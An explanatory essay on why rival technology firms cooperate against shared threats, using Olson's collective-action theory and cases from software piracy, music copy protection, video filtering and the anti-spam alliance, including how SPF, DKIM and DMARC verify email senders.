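# Which threats have moved competing technology firms to cooperate

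## What counts as cooperation between rivals, and what counts as a threat?

Companies that compete for the same customers sometimes work together against a shared problem. Software publishers have joined forces against illegal copying, email providers against spam, banks against card fraud, and online platforms against images of child abuse. Since 2023 the leading AI developers have begun to do the same, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded to work on the safety and security of the most capable AI systems. These efforts differ in how long they took to begin and how much each member gave up for them. One explanation is that rivals cooperate sooner when a danger costs them money than when it hurts somebody else. Testing that idea requires clear definitions of "threat" and "cooperation", since people use both words for very different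 things.

Suppose two banks, A and B, compete for deposits in one city, with no central bank to support them. Another bank fails, and worried customers start to queue outside both. A could lend B enough cash to get through the week. If A lets B fail, it may gain some of B's customers. But depositors cannot easily tell a sound bank from a weak one, so B's failure could just as well lengthen the queue outside A. When is A better off helping?

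*Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, by Yue and Ingram, describes how New York's banks came to cooperate against nineteenth-century panics through the clearing house they had founded in 1853 to settle cheques and notes among themselves. At first they pooled their reserves, but careful banks got nothing for contributing and reckless ones could take larger risks with the pool behind them, so the banks dropped the scheme. From the 1870s, a member short of cash could instead borrow certificates from the clearing house and use them to settle with other members, paying 6 to 10 percent interest to the banks that lent. The interest rewarded lenders and discouraged banks from borrowing if they could manage without it. Yue, Ingram and a third author had earlier estimated that membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56 percent, after allowing for which banks chose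 to join.

### Kinds of threat

A commercial threat is a danger that takes revenue from the firms themselves or raises their costs. A bank run is one example, and an illegal copy of a program is another, at least where it replaces a sale.

A legal threat is a credible prospect of new regulation, prosecution, fines or civil liability. It can affect careful and careless firms alike. The US government once charged all chemical producers a fee towards cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not work out which of them had contributed waste. The prospect of another such charge would be a legal threat to every producer.

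Harm to outsiders is damage that initially falls on users or the public rather than on the firms. For example, when a fraudster persuades a bank customer to transfer her savings to him, she loses the money and her bank may lose nothing.

The words "at first" matter because a danger can change from one kind to another. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, which was harm to outsiders. By February 1985 an American trade magazine was reporting that insurers had become reluctant to cover chemical operations unconnected to the accident, so the disaster had become a commercial threat to those companies.

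A trigger is the event or pressure that made rivals start cooperating, as distinct from the reason they gave.

### Five steps of depth

Rivals who meet twice a year for lunch and rivals who can fine each other are both cooperating. A rough scale of five steps separates them:

1. Talking. After a scandal over a sweatshop in El Monte in 1995, some Californian clothing firms approached their main competitors about an alliance against sweatshops. Nothing came of it, because the competitors suspected another form of competition behind the offer.
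2. Sharing information. Members of the New York clearing house had to report their condition to it every week.
3. A common standard. American chemical makers adopted the codes of a programme called Responsible Care, whose first element dealt with telling a plant's neighbours about its risks and preparing for emergencies.
4. Joint enforcement. The clearing house could audit a member's books at any moment, and it suspended or even expelled banks that refused to share the burden in a crisis.
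5. Mutual restraint, where rivals agree to hold back something each could profit from alone. Hotel owners at Niagara Falls limited development that would have spoiled the scenery their guests came to see.

An organization can fit more than one step. The clearing house began by settling cheques, but it also made its members keep high reserves, money each could have lent at a profit, so it partly belonged to the fifth step too. The scale measures how far firms have bound themselves, and a group can rank high on it while the harm continues.

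### Why a shared interest is not enough

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called it a logical mistake to assume that groups with a common interest will act on it. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not do so unless someone coerces them or offers each a separate reward, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it.

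The reason lies in what Olson called a collective good, a benefit that reaches everyone in a group no matter who paid for it. A lower tax on an industry is a collective good for its firms. Each firm gets the lower tax whether or not it lobbied, so each would like the others to do the lobbying. Economists call it free riding when someone benefits from others' effort without contributing. In Olson's formula, a member comes out ahead by paying the whole cost itself if F × V is greater than C, or equivalently if F is greater than C/V, where V is the total gain to the group, C is the total cost of getting it, and F is the fraction of the gain that goes to that member.

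Olson accordingly sorted groups into three types. In a "privileged" group, at least one member has a large enough share of the benefit to provide the good alone, so someone probably will. A "latent" group has so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them contributes, and the good is not provided without "selective incentives", which reward only those who contribute or punish only those who don't. In an "intermediate" group, no member would provide the good alone, but members can see what the others do. Olson thought theory could not predict whether an intermediate group would provide the good, only that it never would without some coordination.

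A handful of large technology companies that watch each other closely is a clear example of an intermediate group, so Olson's theory leaves the outcome open for most of the cases that matter here. It does help identify what to look for: how large the biggest firm's share of the loss is, whether each firm can see what the others do, and whether members get something that outsiders do not. The New York banks' certificates met the last condition, since only members could borrow them. According to Econlib's account, Olson argued that the organisers of collective action have to find a way to get people to contribute, not that collective action must fail.

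He also explained why the same companies can be allies on one issue and enemies on another. Firms lobbying for a tariff welcome every ally, and a firm that does not join takes nothing from the rest. But when firms hold back output to raise prices, a single holdout can expand and take the sales the others gave up. The agreement therefore needs nearly everyone, and each firm can refuse to join unless it gets a larger share. Threats divide in much the same way. Joint defence, where rivals pool effort against an outside attacker and give up no business to each other, is like lobbying. Mutual restraint is like the price agreement, so it depends much more on enforcement.

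### A worked example

In a hypothetical industry, five firms sell similar products that do some harm. Each firm can spend 12 on prevention, and each that does reduces total harm by 100. The industry bears a share α (alpha) of the harm through lost sales, refunds or fines, split equally among the five firms. Everyone else bears the rest.

If one firm spends its 12, the industry saves 100α and that firm saves a fifth of this, 20α. The firm therefore gains by acting alone if α exceeds 0.6. If all five spend, harm falls by 500, the industry saves 500α, and each firm saves 100α, so they all gain if α exceeds 0.12. When k firms act, every firm saves 20αk, including those that spent nothing.

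| Industry's share of the harm (α) | Each firm saves if one firm acts | Each firm saves if all five act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 70 | Every firm acts without waiting for the others |
| 0.40 | 8 | 40 | Any two acting together already profit |
| 0.15 | 3 | 15 | Only all five acting together profit |
| 0.10 | 2 | 10 | No group of them profits |

The problem arises when α is between 0.12 and 0.6. At 0.4, for example, when all five firms take part, each saves 40 and spends 12, for a net gain of 28. A firm that drops out while the other four continue saves 32 and spends nothing, so it gains 4 more by leaving. If all five drop out for this reason, they gain nothing, though each would have preferred the 28.

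When α, the share of the harm that the five firms together bear, is below 0.12, they have no common interest in prevention. Society would still avoid 100 of harm for every 12 spent, but the firms would lose money even if they trusted each other completely. Only law, liability or conscience can then get them to act. A law can require the spending, and managers with a conscience give some weight to the harm to outsiders. Liability raises α. If α is 0.1 and a new rule, known as a liability shift, makes the firms compensate victims for half of all the harm, α rises to at least 0.5. The firms would then have good reason to cooperate, though still not quite enough to act alone.

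The thresholds depend on the assumptions. With nine equal firms instead of five, the threshold for acting alone rises to 1.08, higher than α can go, while the threshold for acting together stays at 0.12. This illustrates Olson's point about group size. If organising the joint effort costs each firm another 3 in meetings and staff, the threshold for acting together rises to 0.15. If one of the five firms bears half of the industry's loss, it will act alone once α passes 0.24. The other four, with an eighth of the loss each, would need an α of 0.96, so they can let the largest firm pay. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

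Some evidence suggests that the largest firms' losses do count for more in practice. In *my publications*, an annotated list of his own work, Barnett summarises his 2013 study of trade associations, which tended to raise their spending when the biggest firms' profits fell, but not necessarily when the whole industry's did. A threat that hurts many small companies may therefore lead to less cooperation than one that hurts the market leader.

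The example gives some support to the idea that commercial threats bring rivals together sooner, since such threats start with a high α and harm to outsiders starts with a low one. But when α is above 0.6, no firm needs its rivals, and each may hire its own investigators and lawyers. Firms might still cooperate to share the cost or to do more, as Olson allowed, but they could also take years to do so.

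### When one firm's failure stains all

Reputation, like law, can raise a low α. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that the firms in an industry share a "reputation commons", which any one of them can damage for all the others, as any user can damage a common pasture or fishery. The commons exists only where people cannot or do not tell companies apart, so that one firm's failure harms the rest.

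Yue and Ingram give several reasons why people lump companies together. Firms in an industry use similar technology and methods, so a fault in one suggests a fault in the others. Outsiders usually lack the knowledge to judge between them, or would find it too expensive to acquire. People also remember extreme events, which affect how they see the whole group. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one market-research index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25 percent, though the accident was BP's alone.

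Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tried to measure the effect using 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They compared the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the five days after each accident with what the movement of the whole market would have predicted. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm reduced the value of others in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care in late 1989, the figure was about 1.1 percent, and afterwards it was negligible. The other companies could lose more without any change at their own plants, because investors had changed how they interpreted someone else's accident. In the terms of the worked example, a disaster can raise α for a whole industry at once.

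A reputation commons differs from a fishery, however. Fish stocks recover only if people catch fewer fish, but a good public relations campaign can improve an industry's reputation while the harm continues. Yue and Ingram accept this objection in general but offer the New York banks as an exception, because their clearing house did discipline its members. It had about 50 to 60 members, all in one city, who knew each other's business and could expel a cheat. Few modern industries are like that, so when a scandal drives rivals to cooperate, it is worth checking whether they set out to reduce the damage or the bad press.

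### Why triggers are hard to identify

When companies join forces, they write their own account of why, and they pick a flattering reason. Firms that cooperate to head off a new law have little to gain by saying so. Critics of industry self-regulation have long suspected this motive, but press releases are not enough to confirm or refute it.

Pressures also tend to arrive together. A scandal brings angry customers, nervous insurers, lawsuits and draft legislation within a few months of each other, and even the people involved may not know which one led them to cooperate. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King argues that effective programmes rely on coercion by campaigning organisations or on the threat of government regulation. If he is right, a legal threat may well be behind an effort that looks commercial or charitable, and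 finding one proves little about what started the effort.

It can also be hard to say when a threat began. Losses from crime usually grow gradually, so a researcher who dates the threat from the first complaint will find a much slower response than one who dates it from the first really bad year. The response can be just as hard to date. Parts of what became Responsible Care began shortly after Bhopal, but the programme itself came five years later, and either could be the starting point. Amer and Bonardi, who study how companies deal with activists, point out that a company may tighten its own rules to pre-empt a campaign, in which case the cooperation comes before any visible trigger.

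The hardest problem is that failures leave few records. Two executives who discussed an alliance and gave up may have left only a few emails. Anyone who studies only the successful alliances will find a threat before each one and may conclude that threats produce cooperation, having missed the threats that didn't. Barnett and King warn of a related error, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter dismissed as "bad functionalism." It is the assumption that an institution exists because of a problem it could solve. To avoid this error, they measured the problem before and after the institution appeared. Even so, they stay agnostic about whether the losses they measured drove the chemical companies to act.

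The cases can still be compared, but it is better to rely on facts that firms cannot easily misrepresent. Four of these matter most for piracy, spam, fraud, abuse material, security flaws and AI. The first is who was losing money before the cooperation began, and whether the largest firms were among them. The second is when the losses became serious, and when any new law, lawsuit or liability rule came into view. The third is what the firms did afterwards, including anything they tried separately or abandoned. The fourth is how far up the five steps they went and whether they stayed there. If firms lost money for years but did nothing until a bill reached parliament, that counts against the commercial explanation, whatever the founders said at the launch.

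## Did piracy unite the firms that were losing money to it?

Piracy, the copying of a work without its owner's permission, is an almost purely commercial threat. The owner bears the loss, as an AI developer does when another company trains a cheaper model on its outputs, and the person who makes the copy saves money. In the early 1980s, an office could already buy one copy of a spreadsheet and install it on every machine, but software publishers did not join forces until 1988. The delay suggests that lost sales alone do not bring rivals together quickly.

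### Software publishers

Publishers first tried to defend themselves individually with copy protection, which made a program check for something on the original disk that an ordinary copy would lack. In the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), a recorded discussion among people who had run the early industry and its trade associations, Dan Bricklin, co-creator of the spreadsheet VisiCalc, recalled that genuine disks failed, customers needed expensive support, and people copied the programs anyway. He said sales rose when publishers removed the protection. Another participant had heard that the US Department of Defense refused to buy a protected spreadsheet from Lotus when Microsoft and others sold alternatives, but wanted a historian to check the story. If it is true, a publisher that used copy protection on its own risked losing customers to competitors.

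The trade associations were slow too. When ADAPSO, an older body for computer services and software companies, found a clear case of illegal copying, its software members wanted to sue. But ADAPSO also represented systems integrators, who counted the offender as a major customer, and it decided against a lawsuit. Ken Wasch, a former government lawyer, founded the Software Publishers Association (SPA) in 1984 and offered to sue where ADAPSO would not. By his own account, though, SPA was a "paper tiger" for four years, giving interviews and running a few advertisements. Its first members mostly sold games and educational programs. Microsoft, Lotus and Ashton-Tate, which had much more to lose from copying in offices, joined only in 1987.

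In November 1987 Hong Kong customs officers raided nine counterfeiting operations, using information from seven American companies. According to Ashton-Tate's press release *Seven U.S. Companies Take Action to Fight Software Copyright Infringement* (1987), the officers arrested ten people and seized over 20,000 fake manuals and disks. Ashton-Tate's lawyer had directed the private investigators, but the haul included Lotus 1-2-3, WordPerfect and Microsoft's MS-DOS as well as Ashton-Tate's own dBASE. The publishers probably acted together because the counterfeiters copied several companies' programs, so one investigation could help several victims.

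Eleven months later, as The Boston Globe's *Business Firms Unite* (1988) reported, Microsoft, Lotus, WordPerfect, Autodesk, Aldus and Ashton-Tate formed what became known as the Business Software Alliance (BSA). Five of the six had taken part in the Hong Kong operation. Microsoft competed with Lotus in spreadsheets and with WordPerfect in word processing, but Autodesk's drafting software and Aldus's page-layout program had no close rival among the founders, so the group was somewhat less an alliance of competitors than it appears.

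BSA took on piracy abroad, while SPA continued to handle piracy in the United States. In SPA's first audit, in 1988, Wasch acted for Microsoft, WordPerfect, Ashton-Tate and Lotus. He wrote to the car-rental company Hertz and demanded to inspect its offices in Oklahoma City. Hertz agreed to pay the retail price of each unlicensed copy. In one night, teams compared the software on about 500 computers with the purchase records. At about two in the morning, Hertz's lawyer offered $70,000 to end the audit, and Wasch refused. The final settlement was about $30,000, because 96 percent of the software was legal.

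Audits like this one paid for themselves. SPA's settlements peaked at roughly $3.5 million a year, and Wasch thought that fear of an audit had persuaded many companies to buy licences. Work abroad cost far more than it brought in. SPA spent $250,000 pursuing pirates in Malaysia and found hundreds more ready to replace them. The large publishers, which belonged to both SPA and BSA, pressed SPA to hand over its American earnings, and it gave BSA more than $1 million. Wasch resented this because SPA also had small members with other priorities, so his account is hardly neutral. But his claim that by 2004 only Microsoft could afford to fight piracy in poorer countries fits Olson's prediction that the largest member of a group ends up paying for the rest.

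BSA sued, lobbied and ran publicity campaigns. In December 1990 it obtained the first British order for a surprise search of a company's offices for illegal copies, according to *Business Software Alliance* in FOLDOC, an online computing dictionary. Much of its lobbying used American trade policy. Under a procedure called Special 301, the US Trade Representative lists countries that protect intellectual property poorly, and the government can impose sanctions on them. Congress created the procedure in August 1988, two months before BSA's launch. The Hong Kong raid came before Special 301, so the procedure cannot have started the cooperation, but it may help explain why the publishers set up a permanent office in Washington.

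### How far to trust the loss estimates

Piracy statistics from industry groups were the main evidence in Special 301 reviews, which gave BSA a reason to want large numbers. *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics* explains that BSA's consultants estimated piracy instead of counting pirated copies. They multiplied the number of computers in a country, N, by a typical number of programs per computer, λ (lambda), to estimate the programs in use. They then subtracted legitimate sales, S, and treated the remainder as pirated, which gives a piracy rate of 1 − S/(λN).

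The estimated piracy rate depends heavily on λ, the number of programs assumed per computer. Suppose a country has 1 million computers and its people bought 500,000 programs. If λ is 2.5, there are 2 million pirated copies and the piracy rate is 80 percent. If people run only 1.5 programs per computer, there are 1 million pirated copies and the rate is 67 percent. Until 2002 the consultants took λ from American market research. A new firm took over in 2003, surveyed users in 15 countries and projected the results onto the others. The average published piracy rate fell by 2.0 percentage points a year before the change and by 1.1 afterwards. In 2007 it was just over 55 percent, whereas the earlier trend would have put it near 45.

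Converting pirated copies into dollar losses requires a further assumption, that every copy is a lost sale at full price. InternetNews' *Software Piracy Down, Losses Up* (2005) reported BSA's estimate of $33 billion in losses for 2004, which relies on this assumption because it is roughly the value of the software people had installed minus the value of what they had bought. For *Intellectual Property* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed experts who doubted the assumption, which BSA also used to estimate $9 billion in US losses for 2008. According to GAO, counting each copy as a lost sale makes sense only if the fake is almost as good as the original, the buyer pays full price, and the buyer believes it is genuine. Someone who installs a colleague's copy for free meets only the first of these conditions.

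Some copying may have helped publishers. GAO noted that people who learn a program from a pirated copy may later buy it because switching would take effort, and Bricklin said publishers gradually realised this. BSA's language changed over the years, and TorrentFreak's *PC Software Piracy Decreases Worldwide But Remains Rampant* (2018) gives BSA's piracy figure as a "commercial value" of $46.3 billion.

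The headline figures are therefore poor evidence of how much the founders were losing. The founders' spending is better evidence that they were losing something, because they paid for investigators before they had any such estimates to publicise.

### Record labels and device makers

The record labels needed help from companies outside their industry. In the late 1990s listeners began turning CDs into MP3 files, which they could send each other over the internet, and electronics companies began selling portable players for them. According to Stereophile's *SDMI Compromises with MP3, Will Release Spec Soon*, the labels turned to cooperation after their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), lost a legal battle against the format. They responded with the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a forum that formed in late 1998 and eventually had about 200 members,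 including labels, electronics manufacturers, and software and security companies.

SDMI planned two phases. In Phase I, players would accept any music file but convert MP3s into a form that users could not pass from computer to computer. In Phase II, players would recognise and reject pirated copies by using watermarks, which are patterns of inaudible changes to the sound that a device can detect. Protected recordings would carry a robust watermark, which survives compression into a format like MP3, and a fragile one, which does not. If a player found the robust mark but the fragile one was damaged, that would indicate that somebody had compressed the recording, perhaps to send it to friends, and the player could refuse to play it.

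In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to break six candidate technologies, four of them watermarks. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001), SDMI supplied one song with and without each watermark, plus a second song only in marked form. Contestants had about three weeks to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound, and an automated system told them by email whether they had succeeded. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a group that beat all four watermarks. The group gave up its share of a small cash prize because claiming it required signing away the right to discuss their findings.

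SDMI tried to stop the group from presenting its paper. Oppenheim, the SDMI Foundation's secretary and an RIAA lawyer, warned Felten in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter* (2001) that publication could expose the researchers to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law against tools for breaking copy protection. He urged them to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. On 26 April Felten (2001) told the workshop that his group would not risk a lawsuit. The researchers then went to court, and in August they presented the paper at another conference after the industry promised not to sue. A judge dismissed their case in November. By then the RIAA was saying that "we felt Felten should publish his findings", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002).

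The dispute embarrassed SDMI, but the project was failing before anyone tried to break a watermark. In April 2000, five months before the contest, SDMI's director, Leonardo Chiariglione, complained to members at a meeting in Los Angeles that whole industries were using their vetoes to protect their own business models (Jones 2000, *SDMI*). Device makers had already resisted a ban on MP3 files. One member said in private that firms claimed to support SDMI while preparing products for a world without it, because their competitors were already selling players that did not comply with it.

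If two music players cost the same and one refuses some of the songs on a customer's computer, most customers will buy the other. A device maker that added this screening would pay to develop it and lose sales, while the labels would get the benefit. SDMI depended on device makers all accepting this restraint, so a single holdout could undo it. Sony had the conflict inside one company, since it owned a record label and also made music players.

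The labels did not agree among themselves either, although they were all losing sales. Healey (2001), in *Initiative to Bar Pirated Music on Portable Players Takes Break*, reported that the five largest had settled on a handful of competing security technologies for their online services. At a trade-show discussion covered by the magazine TWICE, a BMG executive said antitrust law made it "very difficult" to back a single format, but he also admitted that the labels had been slow to make their own choices.

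SDMI's rules required near unanimity. In May 2001, after evaluating the proposals, the members announced in Amsterdam that they had no consensus on any combination of technologies. According to a filing reported in The Register's *Dead in the watermark, SDMI turns to chips, players?*, 27 members left and nine joined. The group planned to meet in September to reconsider its future, then postponed the meeting indefinitely. Its Phase I specification remained in use, but the group never produced a standard for rejecting pirated music.

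### Video sites

By 2007 people were uploading television clips to websites such as YouTube, which Google had bought the year before. On 18 October a group of companies announced common principles for sites that host users' videos. The initiative came from Disney and Microsoft, according to EDRi's *Some Internet and media companies push for principles on user content* (2007), and the other signatories included CBS, Fox, NBC Universal, Viacom, MySpace, Dailymotion and Veoh. They agreed that sites should compare uploads with a database of protected material and block matches before anybody could watch them. The principles were not legally binding.

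Google, AOL, Yahoo and Facebook stayed out of the agreement (Mark, 2007, *Media Giants Issue Copyright Guidelines*). The campaign group Public Knowledge objected that one without the biggest video hosts could hardly count as self-regulation. The agreement was largely a list of demands from the companies that owned the videos. Even some of the websites that signed had ties to those companies. MySpace and Fox had the same parent company, and Microsoft, itself a victim of piracy, ran a small competitor to YouTube that stood to gain if YouTube had to block more clips.

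YouTube called such mandates "generally a bad idea", according to the legal news service Out-Law, but it launched its own filter that same week. The first version removed copyrighted clips within minutes after they appeared. The filter developed into Content ID, which matches uploads against reference files from copyright owners and lets each owner block a video, track its audience or earn advertising money from it. The advertising option gave YouTube and the owners a shared interest in leaving many copies online, which the 2007 principles did not.

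Google therefore adopted much of the remedy but refused to join the pact. It kept control of the technology and could make separate deals with each studio. Although Google gained viewers from the copying, it was under legal pressure to act against it. World Screen's *Major Media Companies Team for Copyright Pact* noted at the time that Viacom was suing YouTube for $1 billion.

### Internet providers and film studios

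In 2011 five large American internet providers, AT&T, Cablevision, Comcast, Time Warner Cable and Verizon, agreed with film and music companies on a Copyright Alert System. If someone used a subscriber's connection to share copyrighted files, the provider would send the subscriber up to six warnings. Later warnings could come with a temporary slowdown or a page the subscriber had to read, but the agreement did not require providers to disconnect anyone. The warnings began in 2013, and the parties ended the system in January 2017.

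The providers had little to gain directly from the agreement, since they lost no sales to file sharing and annoyed customers might leave. But American law protects a provider from damages over its customers' copying only if it has a policy for cutting off repeat offenders, so the providers cooperated with the copyright owners partly to manage legal risk. Comcast had a further reason, having taken control of NBC Universal earlier that year. Firms can evidently agree to pay for a remedy that brings them little direct benefit, but this agreement required little of them and operated for less than four years.

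The Alliance for Creativity and Entertainment, founded in June 2017, returned to the software publishers' approach. Its 30 founding members included Disney, Warner Bros., Netflix and Amazon, which competed for the same viewers. They pooled money to investigate and sue illegal streaming services and the sellers of devices that connect to them. That October, Netflix and Amazon joined the Hollywood studios in suing the company behind one such device, TickBox TV. The members did not have to change their own services, and a successful case against a pirate site could help all of them, as the Hong Kong raid had helped the software publishers.

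### Who joins, and what they can agree on

Whether a firm loses money to piracy is a good predictor of whether it will join efforts against it. Software publishers, record labels and film studios all sought allies, while device makers, video sites and internet providers mostly had to be persuaded or sued. ADAPSO's own members were divided in the same way.

A shared loss did not guarantee agreement. The five big labels suffered from the same copying but chose incompatible technologies, because the remedy affected how each of them would sell music online. Software publishers had similarly given up copy protection because it made their own products worse. They worked together well once they chose to pursue counterfeiters and offices using unlicensed software, which also brought in some money. This supports a narrower version of the commercial explanation, that rivals who are losing money will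 readily share the cost of pursuing outsiders but have much more trouble agreeing to limit what they sell.

It is harder to judge how quickly piracy led firms to cooperate, because nobody recorded when the software publishers' losses became serious. SPA was about three years old at the time of the Hong Kong raid and about four when it carried out its first audit. The publishers spent part of that time on a remedy each could try alone. SDMI began much sooner after MP3 became popular, but it achieved less.

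## Why did email providers join forces against spam?

Spam, unsolicited advertising emailed in bulk, drew rivals together faster than piracy had. According to figures from the filter company Brightmail, cited in *Can investors learn to love spam?* (Hellweg, 2003), spam rose from 8 percent of all email in 2001 to 41 percent by May 2003. By then three of the largest American email providers, America Online (AOL), Microsoft and Yahoo, had announced an alliance, and within a year they were suing spammers on the same day. Their main technical goal was a way to verify that a message came from the address it displayed. That took much longer, and the big providers did not begin to require it until 2024.

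### What spam cost, and who paid

Spammers paid almost nothing to send a message, but providers had to process every one. IAPP's *The Cost of Spam* (2003) cited an analyst firm's finding that one major provider spent more than $5 million a year on disks just to store spam. Providers also paid for bandwidth, filters and staff to answer complaints. In May 2003, AOL's vice chairman, Ted Leonsis, told a U.S. Senate hearing that AOL, which had 35 million members, was blocking up to 2.4 billion spam messages a day, twice as many as eight weeks earlier, and that members were reporting 9 million more that had got through (*Senate Hearing 108-968*).

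At the same hearing, Brightmail's chief executive, Enrique Salem, cited an estimate that spam cost a provider with a million users $7 million a year. At that rate, EarthLink, with about five million subscribers, would have spent $35 million a year, but its spokeswoman told Hellweg only that fighting spam cost "millions per year". Brightmail sold filters and the providers wanted a new law, so both had reason to choose high numbers. Still, the providers did spend money on servers and filters, as the software publishers had on investigators.

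Spam could also drive customers away. Ira Rubinstein, a Microsoft lawyer, told a House committee that people were abandoning their email accounts because they couldn't cope with the junk (Rubinstein (2003), in *Testimony Before the Committee on Energy and Commerce*), but he gave no numbers. A provider with a better filter could win customers from its rivals, and the providers did compete on filters. But they all stood to lose if people gave up on email altogether, which Leonsis told the senators was a real danger. That probably explains why they kept their filters to themselves and cooperated on other things.

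Users still bore much of the cost. Rubinstein cited an estimate that a million spam messages cost about $250 to send and, even at the minimum wage, $2,800 in wages to delete. In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, roughly 100 times the $200 million or so that spammers and the merchants they advertised earned worldwide. The true ratio is probably higher, since the costs cover only the United States. A provider that bore only a small share of the total harm could therefore still have good reason to fight spam.

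### Why forged senders were a shared problem

Email's original design let the sending computer write any return address. When Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, received a message with a yahoo.com return address, Microsoft could not tell whether Yahoo had sent it, because only Yahoo knew which servers sent its mail. Yahoo could have published a list of them, but the list would have been useless until other providers checked incoming mail against it.

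Salem testified that 90 percent of the spam reaching Brightmail's monitoring network was untraceable or disguised its origin. Companies whose names spammers forged received the angry replies and bounced messages, and crude filters sometimes blacklisted their real domains, the parts of their addresses after the @ sign. Spammers also opened many accounts at once to avoid detection, so providers could help one another by sharing information about them.

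AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo announced their alliance on 28 April 2003. InternetNews' *Spam Becomes Public Enemy #1* called it their first joint initiative. Their joint statement (Microsoft, 2003) covered forged senders, spammers' use of the companies' own services, standards for legitimate marketing, and help for law enforcement. EarthLink had joined by July 2003, and Comcast and British Telecom by June 2004.

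Politics probably influenced when the companies made their announcement, while rising costs gave them the reason to cooperate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was holding a conference on spam that week, and two lawmakers introduced tough bills, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Internet service providers join forces in latest bid to stop to spam*. The bills would punish spammers, and the providers wanted them to pass. The main risk to the providers was a clause telling them which mail to carry or block, and Rubinstein asked Congress to rule that out. Directions on Microsoft's *Anti-Spam Alliance, Team Formed* (2003), an analyst's note, also pointed to spam's growing cost to Hotmail and to MSN, Microsoft's internet service.

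### Four companies in four courts

The CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law that took effect on 1 January 2004, banned false sender information and deceptive subject lines in commercial email. It also gave internet providers, but not individuals, the right to sue. According to Pinsent Masons' *ISPs join forces to sue the spammers*, damages could reach $300 per unlawful message in some circumstances.

On the night of 9 March, AOL, EarthLink, Microsoft and Yahoo filed six lawsuits against hundreds of defendants in federal courts in Virginia, Georgia, Washington state and California. Each company sued over spam sent to its own customers, so they did not need to agree on a common claim or divide any winnings. They did share investigative methods and legal resources, according to their joint statement (Microsoft, 2004). Yahoo accused three men and their companies of running an operation that sent its users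 about 94 million messages in January alone. Most defendants were "John Does" whose names the companies did not yet know, including 75 in EarthLink's suit.

The companies called these the first major industry lawsuits under the Act. Hypertouch, a small Californian provider, had sued first, on 27 February (Holland & Knight, 2004), so the right to sue was valuable even to a firm outside the alliance. The four companies filed a second round of suits that October.

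In June 2004 the group, by then called the Anti-Spam Technical Alliance, published its recommendations, a week after the FTC had urged the industry to verify senders. According to Microsoft's *Anti-Spam Technical Alliance Publishes Industry Recommendations to Help Stop Spam* (2004), the group asked providers to limit how much mail a customer could send, stop programs from opening accounts automatically, and find customers' computers that spammers had taken over. These measures mostly protect other providers' customers, so a company that skips them saves money at its rivals' expense. The members agreed to the recommendations, but the published summary included no penalty for ignoring them. On the five-step scale, the alliance had therefore reached a common standard, at least on paper, and its lawsuits came close to joint enforcement against outsiders.

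Another group, now called the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), also began in 2004. It brought providers together with companies that send bulk email and became the industry's regular forum for discussing spam and agreeing on good practice.

### How a provider checks a sender

The recommendations described two ways to verify a sender, and modern email uses both. An email normally has two sender addresses, one in the "From" line and a hidden return address that mail servers use when they cannot deliver the message.

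In the first method, now called the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the bank uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory, to list the servers that may send its mail. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the domain in the hidden return address and checks whether the computer that delivered the message is on that domain's list. SPF is easy to set up but fails when somebody forwards a message, because the forwarding server is not on the bank's list.

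The second method, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), uses a digital signature. The bank's server signs each message with a secret key, and the bank publishes a matching public key in DNS. The receiving server uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the signed parts. The signature stays valid after simple forwarding, but it usually fails if a mailing list adds a line to the text.

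A spammer can get around SPF and DKIM by registering a domain, publishing a valid server list and key for it, and then writing a bank's address in the "From" line. The message passes both checks because the hidden return address and the signature belong to the spammer's domain, but the reader sees only the bank's name.

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) closes this gap. A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM and the domain verified by that check matches the one in the "From" line. The bank also publishes a policy in which it asks receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail, and it can request reports on mail that uses its name.

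| Message claiming to come from the bank | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own message, sent directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The bank's own message, forwarded unchanged | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A forgery from a spammer who uses his own domain for SPF and DKIM | Pass, for the spammer's domain | Pass, for the spammer's domain | Fail |
| A message from a lookalike domain, bank-alerts.example | Pass | Pass | Pass |

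The last row shows why authentication alone cannot stop spam or phishing, where a criminal poses as a trusted company to steal passwords or money. In the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, Herr and Levine (2026) warn that a message that passes the check is not necessarily safe or welcome. A pass only confirms who sent the message, so that a provider can judge the sender by its past behaviour. The standard also lets receivers ignore the sender's policy, partly because some legitimate messages fail the check.

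### Rival designs

In 2004 the four companies disagreed about which method to use. Microsoft had designed Caller ID, AOL and EarthLink supported SPF, and Yahoo had developed DomainKeys, an early version of DKIM. Hansell (2004) called the resulting deal "a partial truce" in *4 Rivals Almost United on Ways to Fight Spam*. Microsoft had merged Caller ID with SPF to form Sender ID, and each camp agreed to test the other's technology, although Microsoft did not commit to using DomainKeys.

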